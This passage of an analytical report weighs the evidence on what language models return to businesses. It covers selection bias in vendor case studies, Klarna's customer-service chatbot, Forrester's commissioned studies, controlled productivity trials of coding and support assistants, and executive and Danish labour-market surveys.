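| 10% | 25 in 100 | 25 in 100 | 29% |

The average result reported in case studies would be almost the same for a useless product as for a good one. The better product would have more case studies per customer, but to work out that rate, readers would need to know how many customers the vendor could have written about. Google's 1,302 examples would be impressive if 2,000 customers had tried something similar, but much less so if 100,000 had.

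Measurement error makes the published results even more misleading. Suppose the measured effects have the same average and spread as before, but the true effects have a standard deviation of 12 points and measurement error, with a standard deviation of nine points, accounts for the rest of the spread. The published results still average 28%, but the true effects at those insurers average only about 20%, because the vendor has partly selected for measurements that happened to be too high. Some of these insurers would find smaller effects if they measured again a year later.

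Real vendors don't apply a fixed threshold, and they may give a customer's fame or willingness to be named as much weight as its results. Readers therefore can't use the example to work out how much to deduct from a published figure. If a vendor chose customers only for their fame, and famous customers got ordinary results, its published figures would be much less distorted.

### Klarna's customer service, 2024 to 2026

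Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, has the best-known deployment of a language model in customer service. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna expected this to improve that year's profit by $40 million (Fortune, 2024). It said that conversations took two minutes instead of 11 and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. It compared the chatbot's work to that of 700 full-time agents.

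Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that Klarna bought customer service from outside companies and did not employ the agents itself, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Klarna explains*. Many people had taken the figure of 700 to mean that Klarna had replaced that many of its own employees. Because the agents worked for other companies, a fall in Klarna's headcount does not measure how many of them the chatbot replaced.

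The announced figures are also hard to reconcile unless the 11 minutes included waiting or agents handled several chats at once. The chatbot had 2.3 million conversations in its first month. If each had occupied an agent for 11 minutes, Klarna would have needed about 2,600 agents, assuming 160 working hours a month. With 700 agents, each conversation would have taken about three minutes of labour. The fall from 11 minutes to two is therefore probably a better measure of the time customers saved than of the labour saved.

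The story seemed to reverse in May 2025, when FinTech Weekly's *Klarna Reverses Course on AI Customer Support, Resumes Human Hiring* reported Siemiatkowski's admission that relying on AI had reduced quality as well as costs. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna began testing a flexible group of remote workers, hoping they would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" it still paid for through other companies.

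Klarna kept the chatbot running, however. A spokesperson told CX Dive that it still handled two-thirds of enquiries, that response times had improved by 82% and that repeat problems were down 25%. The fall from 11 minutes to two reported at launch is also 82%, so the spokesperson may have been repeating the launch figures. In an interview quoted by OODA Loop, Siemiatkowski said the headlines were wrong and that the chatbot was dealing with 1.3 million "errands" a month, the work of about 800 people.

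At launch, Klarna equated one agent's work with about 3,300 conversations a month, and a year later with about 1,600 errands. An errand may be a bigger unit than a conversation, or Klarna may have changed its method. Either way, the rise in Klarna's estimate from 700 agents to 800 doesn't show that the chatbot was doing more.

The chatbot also seems to have taken the easier enquiries. If it handled two-thirds of them, doing the work of 800 people, while the other third occupied at least 2,000 people, each remaining enquiry took about five times as much labour. Some of those people may have had other duties, but a big difference would not be surprising, and it would mean that automating two-thirds of enquiries saves much less than two-thirds of the work.

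Klarna has continued with this mixture. Fortune (2026) repeated Klarna's figure of 800 agents in February, and Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* gives more than 850 for early 2026. In July, *Klarna’s AI Customer Service Roadmap* (Wilson, 2026) described a system in which AI handles routine requests and customers with complex or sensitive problems can reach a person. AInauten's *Gig workers are endlessly exploited*, a summary of a *Guardian* article, adds that outside gig workers, not permanent staff, take the harder cases.

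Klarna has succeeded in putting a language model into production and has kept it in service for more than two years. The popular stories that AI had replaced its customer service department, and later that the experiment had failed, were both wrong. The size of the saving is less certain, because Klarna itself estimated how many human agents' work the model does.

### How a commissioned study produces a return

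Forrester, a research and consulting firm, sells vendors studies called Total Economic Impact. One of them, *The Total Economic Impact™ Of Google Workspace With Gemini* (2026), examines Google's office software, which includes its Gemini models, and finds a return of 416% over three years. Google paid for the study, supplied the customers' names and commented on the text, while Forrester kept editorial control.

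Forrester interviewed six managers at five companies. It then combined their experiences into a fictional "composite" company with 20,000 employees and $4 billion in revenue, and calculated that company's return. Half of the benefit comes from one line of the calculation:

**16,000 users × 3 hours a week × 50 weeks × $30 an hour × 50% × 85% = $30.6 million a year**

The 16,000 users are the 80% of employees who use Gemini regularly. The three hours come from the interviewees, whose companies had surveyed their staff. The 50% is Forrester's standard assumption about the share of saved time that employees spend on productive work, and the 85% lowers the estimate to account for risk. Forrester discounts future amounts by 10% a year to get their present value.

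| Item | Present value over three years |
|---|---|
| Time saved with Gemini | $76.1 million |
| NotebookLM (a research tool) and translation | $34.2 million |
| Faster collaboration and app development | $30.7 million |
| Security and IT savings | $6.5 million |
| Old software retired | $6.0 million |
| **All benefits** | **$153.4 million** |
| **All costs** | **$29.7 million** |

The return is ($153.4 million − $29.7 million) ÷ $29.7 million, or 416%. Much of it depends on how one values employees' time. Cancelling old software and security tools saves $10.1 million, about a third of the costs. Another $15.9 million comes from not having to replace 1,200 employees, because translation software lets the composite company keep people who speak other languages. This benefit appears to come from one interviewee's company, which had bought a firm with over 1,200 staff. A company that makes no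 such acquisition would not get it. Even with the $15.9 million included, the return would be −12% if saved time were worth nothing.

Forrester also adds up time savings in a way that can look implausible. It credits a NotebookLM user with saving ten hours a week, and the same person may save another three with Gemini and almost one through better collaboration, for a total of nearly 14 hours. Some of these hours could easily be counted twice, since employees estimate how much time each tool saves them. Forrester also compares Google's tools with customers' older software, so a company that already has a rival's AI assistant should expect smaller savings.

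However, the return would still be 245% if Gemini users saved one hour a week instead of three. The composite company pays only $27 a month per employee for the whole office suite, less than the cost of an hour's work, so almost any real gain in productivity covers the subscription. The study is therefore more convincing about the software's low price than about its benefits.

Forrester (2025) used the same method for Microsoft 365 Copilot and found a return of 116%. It drew on more sources, interviewing 16 people at 12 organisations and surveying 367 people, and assumed a smaller saving of nine hours a month. It also included more time for training, which cost the composite company more than the licences did. But 40% of the benefit came from higher sales, which Forrester attributed to Copilot on the basis of the interviews and survey. Without those sales the return would be 29%, though this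 is a harsh test because it still counts the cost of licences and training for the sales staff.

The difference between 416% and 116% doesn't show that Google's product is better, because the studies use different composite companies, benefits and costs. Forrester warns against using either as a competitive analysis. Forrester's *Total Economic Impact of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024), an earlier study for small and medium-sized businesses, projected a return of between 132% and 353%. Forrester advises readers to put their own estimates into its framework, which is probably the best use of these studies.

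### What vendor surveys and usage data add

Surveys cover far more companies than case studies, but vendors often question only people who already use AI. Google's 2025 survey of 3,466 respondents found that 52% of organisations ran agents in production. Campus Technology's *Google Cloud Study Suggests Early Agentic AI Adopters See Better ROI* (2025) reports that the survey included only companies that had already deployed generative AI. *2026 Work Trend Index Highlights Expanding Role Of AI Agents* (Chowdhry, 2026) explains that Microsoft's 2026 survey of 20,000 workers was also limited to people who used AI. These samples are reasonable for studying users, but they can't show what share of all companies benefit.

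The wording of survey questions can also make opinions look like results. Google Cloud (2026) surveyed more than 2,400 executives and found that 86% agreed that AI drives cost-efficient growth. An executive can agree with that without having measured anything. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* (2026) states that 80% of organisations already have measurable returns from agents, but elsewhere says that they "believe" they do. In Bain's survey, only 23% of respondents could point to higher revenue or lower costs from AI. The surveys covered different people and technologies, but some of the gap probably comes from asking whether there is a return instead of where it is.

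Estimates of time saved have similar problems. OpenAI surveyed 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies and reports that ChatGPT Enterprise users save 40 to 60 minutes per active day. This counts only days when they use ChatGPT, so somebody who uses it two days a week would save 80 to 120 minutes a week, compared with three to five hours for somebody who uses it every workday. Workers who reported saving more than ten hours a week used eight times as many credits as those who reported saving none. Heavier use may save more time, but people whose work suits the models probably also use them more.

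Usage records don't rely on memory, but they measure activity rather than results. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that "frontier" firms, the top 10% by use, produced 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* gives a ratio of 2.6 for January, so the gap widened quickly. OpenAI treats tokens as a proxy for depth of use, but its programming agent, Codex, produced 64% of them in June. A firm could therefore rank near the top because it had many programmers, even if its other departments hardly used AI, or because it wasted tokens.

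Chatterji and colleagues compared use with revenue per employee and found no meaningful relationship once they allowed for other differences between companies. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, points out that the revenue figures date from before the companies adopted ChatGPT. The result therefore shows that companies with high revenue per employee did not go on to use the product more intensively, but it can't show whether using the product raised revenue. Forlini reasonably asks why OpenAI did not extend the study to find out.

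### What case studies are good for

A single reliable case study can show that a use is possible. Klarna's deployment, for example, shows that a large company can put a language model in front of millions of customers. That would hold even if the average result across companies were negative, which one success can't rule out. Case studies are most useful to a company that has a very similar task and needs to know whether anyone has made it work.

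Vendor case studies can also describe how a company deployed a model. OpenAI's *AI in the Enterprise* explains how the bank Morgan Stanley tested models before giving them to its financial advisers. The bank scored summaries for accuracy, relevance and coherence, and had people compare the model's answers with those of expert advisers. A company can copy that procedure whether or not it believes the later claim that 98% of advisers use OpenAI's technology every day. Surveys and usage records rarely contain this kind of detail.

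Missing details also don't imply a bad result, because a customer may have other reasons to withhold them. SIGNAL IDUNA couldn't give a baseline for its 40% improvement without revealing how often it misdirects customers' messages. A customer that published its full costs might reveal a discount that the vendor doesn't offer to everyone. In Google Cloud's *Early wins, big ambitions* (2026), a talk about the German bank Berenberg, the speaker calls the time saving substantial but declines to give the figure. The bank may have a good commercial reason, but nobody outside it can use the claim to estimate a return without the figure.

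A serious buyer can sometimes learn the baseline, the costs and the errors by asking the vendor to arrange a conversation with the customer. But the vendor still chooses which customer the buyer speaks to.

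## What controlled studies find about productivity

Controlled studies estimate the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the model, by observing similar people who work without it. Even a frank customer can't tell a buyer this. Two studies from 2026 find that programmers who use agents complete more code changes, with main estimates of 24% and 46%. The evidence on customer support and office work is older, and most of the gains are smaller.

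### What a comparison group adds

Suppose an insurer gives its claims handlers a summariser in March. Each handler closed 20 claims a day in February and closes 24 in April, an increase of 20%. But the winter storms have ended, and April's claims are simpler. Handlers at another office, which doesn't have the tool yet, went from 20 to 23 over the same months. The estimated effect of the summariser is:

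**(24 − 20) − (23 − 20) = 1 claim a day**

That is about 4% more than the 23 claims expected without the tool. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if both offices would have changed by the same amount without the summariser. Companies often introduce software one department at a time, so researchers can compare each department that has it with those still waiting. The estimate will be wrong if managers started with departments that were already improving.

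Random assignment deals with that problem. If a coin toss decides who gets the tool, keen and experienced handlers will be split about evenly between the groups, and any remaining differences are due to chance. A 95% interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data, shows how much chance could matter. But random assignment can't make up for a poor measure of output, and trials take so long that the models are often obsolete by the time the results appear.

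### Programmers with agents in 2026

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the team has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor and later Claude Code, while Anthropic's models advanced as far as Claude Opus 4.6. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

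At one company, the number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. A vendor could truthfully put that in a case study. A study of the company instead compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. Its main estimate is a gain of 46%. About 12% came as soon as a developer started, and the rest built up with use. The increase beyond 46% reached all developers at once in early 2026. Some of that may also be due to AI, for example because automatic reviewers approved code faster, so AI may have raised the company's output to between about 1.5 and 2.09 times its earlier level.

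Even the 46% is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods should give lower figures, since they average over all the months after adoption, while the 46% applies to the heavy use of April 2026. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive developers use AI more.

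The gain also depended on the age of the code. It was 44% in projects begun since 2022 and 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This should worry banks and insurers, many of which rely on decades-old software.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Reviewing became the bottleneck. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, but that measure would miss problems that take longer to appear, such as code that is hard to maintain.

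Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If AI did raise output by 46%, about 14 of each developer's 44 pull requests that April were extra, and each cost about $60 in tokens, plus the reviewer's time. Many companies would consider that cheap. But He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because this company set no limits on token spending and had many new projects.

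Microsoft's own engineers gained less. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied the company's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI between January and April 2026. The engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so the study measures what the agents added. The researchers used the output of engineers who never tried the agents to predict how many pull requests the first adopters would have merged without the agents. Adopters merged 24% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false start date in October 2025, they found no effect, as expected. The gain had not clearly faded by the end of April.

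Microsoft did not assign the agents at random. All three researchers work there, and they acknowledge that their employment may have influenced their questions and interpretation. Engineers merged 25% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in weeks when they used neither agent, compared with 11% more for Claude Code. This result needs particular care because Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Copilot CLI. Someone who spends a week on holiday or in meetings uses no agent and merges little code, so both figures probably overstate the agents' effect. The comparison also can't show whether the gap comes from the tools or from differences in their users' work.

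### When experienced programmers were slower

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 and found, by contrast, that AI slowed programmers down. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. METR paid them $150 an hour, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet when AI was allowed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

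The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but they believed it had made them faster. They had predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more on writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Fewer than half had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed by a similar amount, which suggests that inexperience with the tool doesn't explain the slowdown.

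These results are now out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial of newer agents, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten programmers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out zero effect.

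METR believes the true gain is larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has two tasks that would take equally long without AI. With AI, one takes 10% longer and the other takes half the time, so the total falls by 20%. If the programmer submits only the first task, METR will measure a 10% increase in time instead of a 20% reduction.

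Agents also made time harder to measure, since programmers could work on something else while an agent was running. METR concludes that programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much faster. The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date, though no equally clean trial has replaced the one that found it.

The other well-known trials tested early versions of GitHub Copilot. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarises field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another very large American company. Developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained most. At least one of the researchers worked for Microsoft. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that access to Copilot in these experiments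 raised weekly pull requests by 13% to 22% at Microsoft, but by only 8% to 9% at Accenture. The same tool can therefore have quite different effects at two employers.

### Customer support

The best-known study of customer support is *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. It uses data on 5,172 support workers from the staggered rollout of an assistant based on an early GPT model. Workers with access to the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in speed and quality, with a gain of 34% for novices, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). The most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

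A randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba found a smaller effect on speed. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, a random half had an assistant, based on Alibaba's Qwen models, that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Alibaba supplied the data and employs two of the researchers. Access to the assistant shortened the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and the whole chat by 1.1%, or about five seconds. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days, so the assistant did not help agents solve more problems.

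These figures include agents who ignored the assistant. On an average day, agents with access used its suggestions in 29% of their chats. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of using it by dividing the effect of access by the rate of use:

**7.9% ÷ 0.287 ≈ 28% less time to identify the problem**

By the same method, chats in which agents used the assistant were about 4% shorter. The effect of access is more relevant to a manager deciding whether to buy the tool, because the company pays for it whether or not employees use it. The effect of use shows what the company might gain if it could persuade more employees to use the tool.

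With the assistant, the best fifth of Alibaba's agents got lower ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Agents often handle several chats at once, and when the best ones used the assistant in a chat, they spent longer away from that customer. The result suggests that Alibaba should have given the assistant to weaker agents first.

Customer support tools have changed since these studies. Companies such as Klarna now use models to answer many customers directly, and experiments in which a model advises a person don't measure the effect of doing that.

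### Office work

Microsoft tested its 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams, on 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half of the workers received Copilot for six months, and Microsoft's software recorded what they did. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, whose marketing team recruited the firms.

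Workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours on email each week, out of an average of nearly 12, with an interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.7 hours. They replied to about as many emails as before. Time spent in meetings didn't change, although people used Copilot more in Teams than anywhere else. The number of documents they completed didn't change either, though regular users finished documents written with colleagues about 25% faster. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle their own inbox, but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The median worker had only one close colleague with Copilot.

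The researchers estimate that people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week. This is probably too high, because the method assumes that occasional users saved nothing and so attributes the whole effect to regular users. The recorded time also includes gaps of up to 15 minutes between emails, so someone who answers them in one batch appears to save time even if each email takes just as long.

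How often workers use Copilot seems to depend more on their employer than on the type of work they do. At one firm, workers with Copilot used it in 6% of weeks on average, and at another in 75%. A worker's employer predicted their use about twice as well as the amount of emailing, meeting and writing they had done before the trial.

The British government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* gave licences to 20,000 employees in late 2024 and relied mainly on what staff reported. Employees said Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day (Werner, 2025, *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*), which Microsoft converts into nearly two weeks a year per person.

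The Department for Business and Trade, which took part, also published its own evaluation of 1,000 licences. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that the evaluation found small time savings on most tasks, especially writing, but no evidence that these had improved productivity. Some tasks took longer. Staff made slides more than seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*.

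The Department for Business and Trade's evaluation of Copilot found no evidence of a productivity gain, but it could hardly have detected one if it existed. The department describes its method as having no counterfactual, and only 32% of participants completed the diaries that supplied most of the data. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* notes that about 70% of the licences went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. Choosing some users at random made them more typical of the department, but it couldn't show how they would have performed without Copilot.

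The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) has a stronger design. It covers 3,549 staff with licences and surveys a comparison group as well as users. The surveys still depend on people's own estimates, and staff with and without licences may have differed in ways the department did not measure.

### Felt and measured savings

People's estimates of the time they save are not always too high. Microsoft measured savings of 1.3 hours a week on email alone, or about 16 minutes a day, and 3.6 hours a week for regular users, or about 43 minutes a day. British civil servants' estimate of 26 minutes a day is therefore plausible. But METR's trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI saves them any time, so a company should check some estimates against records before relying on them.

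Effort may explain part of the error. Some of METR's programmers found the work less tiring with AI, and people can easily mistake easier work for faster work. Another problem is that AI changes which tasks people do. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a study of one company's spending on tokens, 25% of respondents described work they would otherwise have postponed or given to somebody else. One engineer said of a problem that would have taken weeks, "we would never have picked it up". The solution may be valuable, but the company didn't save weeks of labour. Epoch AI similarly argues that estimates of how long people would take to write AI-produced code overstate the saving, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

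Estimates may also leave out the time colleagues spend dealing with workslop (low-quality AI-generated work). The survey in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* asked respondents only about their own tool, so the hours they reported exclude time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material.

Knowing about these errors seems to make people more cautious. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

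### Why the results differ

| Workers | Tools and period | Basis of comparison | Main result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers at a software company | Cursor and Claude Code, to April 2026 | Staggered adoption | 46% more pull requests |
| Microsoft engineers | Claude Code and Copilot CLI, early 2026 | Prediction from non-users | 24% more pull requests |
| Open-source programmers, second trial | Newer agents, from August 2025 | Random, by task | 4% to 18% less time, neither significant |
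| Open-source programmers, first trial | Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7, early 2025 | Random, by task | 19% more time |
| Alibaba's newer support agents | Qwen assistant, early 2024 | Random, by person | 1.1% shorter chats |
| Office workers at 66 firms | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2023–24 | Random, by person | 1.3 fewer hours of email a week |
| Technical support agents | Early GPT assistant | Staggered rollout | 15% more issues resolved an hour |

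Some of the results differ less than they seem to, because some studies report time and others report output. If a task takes 18% less time, a programmer can do 22% more tasks an hour (1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22). METR's later estimate for its returning programmers is therefore close to Microsoft's 24%, although far less certain. In an early trial of GitHub Copilot, freelancers took 56% less time to write a simple program, so they more than doubled their output per hour.

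The task also matters. Every freelancer in that trial had the same small, self-contained assignment. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the trial with METR's first one and attributes the difference in results to the complexity of the tasks. The study by He and colleagues supports this explanation, because it found a contrast between new and old projects among developers at the same company with the same tools.

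The effect of experience is less consistent. Novices gained most in customer support and in the early Copilot trials, probably because the model gave them knowledge that their colleagues already had. In their study of agents, He and colleagues found no significant differences between junior and senior engineers, and managers gained most, perhaps because many had written little code before. At Microsoft, both the newest and the longest-serving engineers gained more than those in between. A company therefore shouldn't assume that agents will mainly help its juniors, because someone who can divide up a project and judge the results may gain just as much.

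Better models probably contributed to the change from the slowdown METR found in early 2025 to the gains of 2026, but the studies also differ in their programmers, projects and measures. A study by He and colleagues looked for an extra gain among AI users after each of three major model releases and found none that was statistically significant. By then, so few developers were working without AI that the study could easily have missed a real gain.

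The same tool can also look useful or useless depending on what is measured. Alibaba's assistant looks good on customer ratings but useless on repeat contacts. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) cites earlier research by He and others, which found that programmers using Cursor finished tasks faster at first but wrote poorer code that later slowed their projects down. A trial that lasts a few weeks and counts completed tasks would show only the benefit.

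### Uses without controlled evidence

None of these studies tests a model that runs a whole business process with little human involvement, as Allianz's agents do for spoiled-food claims. There also appear to be no controlled studies of claims handling, underwriting, contract review in live legal work or searching a company's internal documents. Vendors' case studies cover several of these tasks, but they rarely have a comparison group. Companies may run their own trials and keep the results private.

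A few experiments go beyond individual tasks. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2026) uses field experiments in seven parts of an online retailer's business and measures revenue, which is closer to what a company wants to know than time saved. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) studied teams and concluded that AI changes both how they perform and how expertise and social connections work within them.

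Researchers at Harvard Business School registered a trial of office agents, *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, at a large company for February 2026. It compares agents that draw on local knowledge with a centrally developed agent and with the standard Microsoft 365 Copilot. All three groups use AI, so the trial is better suited to finding which approach works best than to measuring how much any of them saves.

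## Why individual time savings may not show in company results

Suppose a language model cuts the time some tasks take by 30%, these tasks fill 20% of working hours, and 60% of staff use the model for them. The company then frees:

**30% × 20% × 60% = 3.6% of its working hours**

Each employee who uses the model saves 6% of the week, or about 29 minutes a day, close to the 26 minutes that British civil servants reported for Copilot. In a company with 10,000 employees, the time saved equals the working time of 360 people. Even if the company uses all of that time as productively as the rest, its output rises by only about 3.7%. Revenue per employee can easily change that much in a year because of prices, competitors or the weather, so a real saving of half an hour a day per user may not show in the accounts.

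Employees would have to use language models far more to save much more time. American employees use AI for about 1.8 hours a week on average, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). Even if each of those hours replaced two hours of ordinary work, the net saving would be under 5% of a 40-hour week. Agents could save more, because they can work while the employee does something else.

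### Where the freed hours go

A company can use the time in four ways, which affect its accounts differently:

| Use of the time | What changes first | When it affects the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| More work | Output | When customers buy the extra output |
| Better work | Quality or speed | Later, if customers stay longer or pay more |
| Slack | Employees' workload | Perhaps never, or when fewer people resign |
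| Fewer staff | The wage bill | When people leave and the company doesn't replace them |

Companies can't easily turn individual time savings into staff cuts. Seventeen users together save about as many hours as one full-time employee works, but if they do 17 different jobs, the company can't cut any of those jobs. Cutting staff is easier in a claims department, where hundreds of people do the same work.

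*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that 85% of Danish chatbot users put saved time into other tasks. About 30% spent more time on the tasks where they had saved it, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. The employer benefits only if the other tasks are worth doing. People tend to do their most valuable work first, so an extra half hour may go to something that could have waited. If the freed hours are worth half as much as an average hour, the 3.7% gain in output shrinks to about 1.9%.

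### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives between November 2025 and January 2026. Nine in ten saw no effect on productivity, which they judged by sales per employee, and more than 90% saw no effect on employment over the past three years. The average productivity gain was 0.29%, according to NBER.

Yotzov and colleagues also asked the executives about the next three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. Nearly half of the expected productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people, mostly through reduced hiring. In the United States, executives predicted a 1.2% cut in jobs at their firms, while workers predicted a 0.5% increase.

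Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American financial executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and described adoption as widespread but shallow. The median firm with at least 500 employees expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026. Median spending per employee at these firms was $258, less than a day's pay for a claims handler earning $40 an hour. Subscriptions, services and training made up 54% of AI spending at large firms and 65% at smaller ones.

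These executives reported larger productivity gains than those in the other survey:

| | Yotzov and colleagues | Baslandze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | United States, Britain, Germany, Australia | United States |
| Past effect of AI on productivity | 0.29% over three years | 0.6% or 1.8% in 2025 |
| Expected effect | 1.4% over three years | 1.8% or 3.0% in 2026 |

The second column has two figures in each row because Baslandze and colleagues measured productivity in two ways. For the lower figures, they asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, then subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue. If AI raised revenue by 1% and cut staff by 0.5%, for example, productivity rose by 1.5%. For the higher figures, which come from a March version of the study, they asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker.

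An executive who sees staff preparing reports faster may reasonably say that output per worker has risen, even if the company has not sold anything more. This probably explains much of the gap between the two measures, and it makes the lower one better suited to the question about sales per employee. On those measures, both surveys put the average gain to date below 1%.

The survey's answer options may also explain part of the difference. Baslandze and colleagues offered ranges such as "1 to 5%", which they counted as 3%. If 60% of executives chose that range and the rest chose "no change", the average would be 1.8%, even if the true gain at most of the firms was close to 1%. The researchers found similar results when they converted the ranges in other ways, so this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. American executives also seem more optimistic than those elsewhere. In the four-country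 survey, they expected productivity to rise by about 2.3% over three years, compared with the average of 1.4%.

Baslandze and colleagues suggest that revenue gains follow output gains with a delay. Their evidence is that the gains in output per worker that executives reported for 2025 closely match the revenue-based gains the same executives expected for 2026. That may be right, but the 2026 figure is a forecast, so the match could show only that the executives believe in the delay.

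### Pay and hours in Denmark

Official records don't depend on executives' opinions. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, such as accounting, customer support and software development. They linked the answers to monthly records of pay and hours, and compared how both had changed for chatbot users and non-users since the release of ChatGPT.

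They found no effect on either, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The same was true of daily chatbot users and of people who reported large productivity gains. The study's first version had ruled out effects above 1%, according to FlowingData (2025), so the newer estimate is less precise, but it still centres on zero. Workers' own accounts match the records. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary by RFBerlin, the institute that published the study, reports that 98% of users saw no effect on their earnings.

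Unchanged pay doesn't prove that productivity was unchanged, because an employer can keep the gain. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check this directly, since their records of firms' revenue ended in 2022. They did find that employment and total wages had not changed at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, compared with other workplaces. Most employers had evidently not used the saved time to reduce their workforce, but they may have produced more or better work, which these records would not show.

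The study's records stop in December 2024, before coding agents became common, so it is strong evidence about chat assistants in their first two years but weak evidence about anything later.

Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, often to IT support or office work, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. These workers were too few to raise the average. Workers already on their way to better jobs may also have been more eager to try chatbots.

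### Bottlenecks

Saving time at one stage of a process helps little if another stage limits output. Say an insurer's customers submit 105 claims a day, its handlers can prepare 100, and its managers can approve 110. A summariser then raises the handlers' capacity by 30%, to 130. The insurer still completes only 105 claims a day, an increase of 5%, because there are no more to process. If the managers could approve only 102, the increase would be 2%.

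The insurer's handlers now need only about 80% of their time to prepare 105 claims. An insurer doesn't want its customers to have more claims, so it can't use the spare time to grow as a software company might. It gains only if it gives the handlers other useful work, such as approving claims, or employs fewer handlers.

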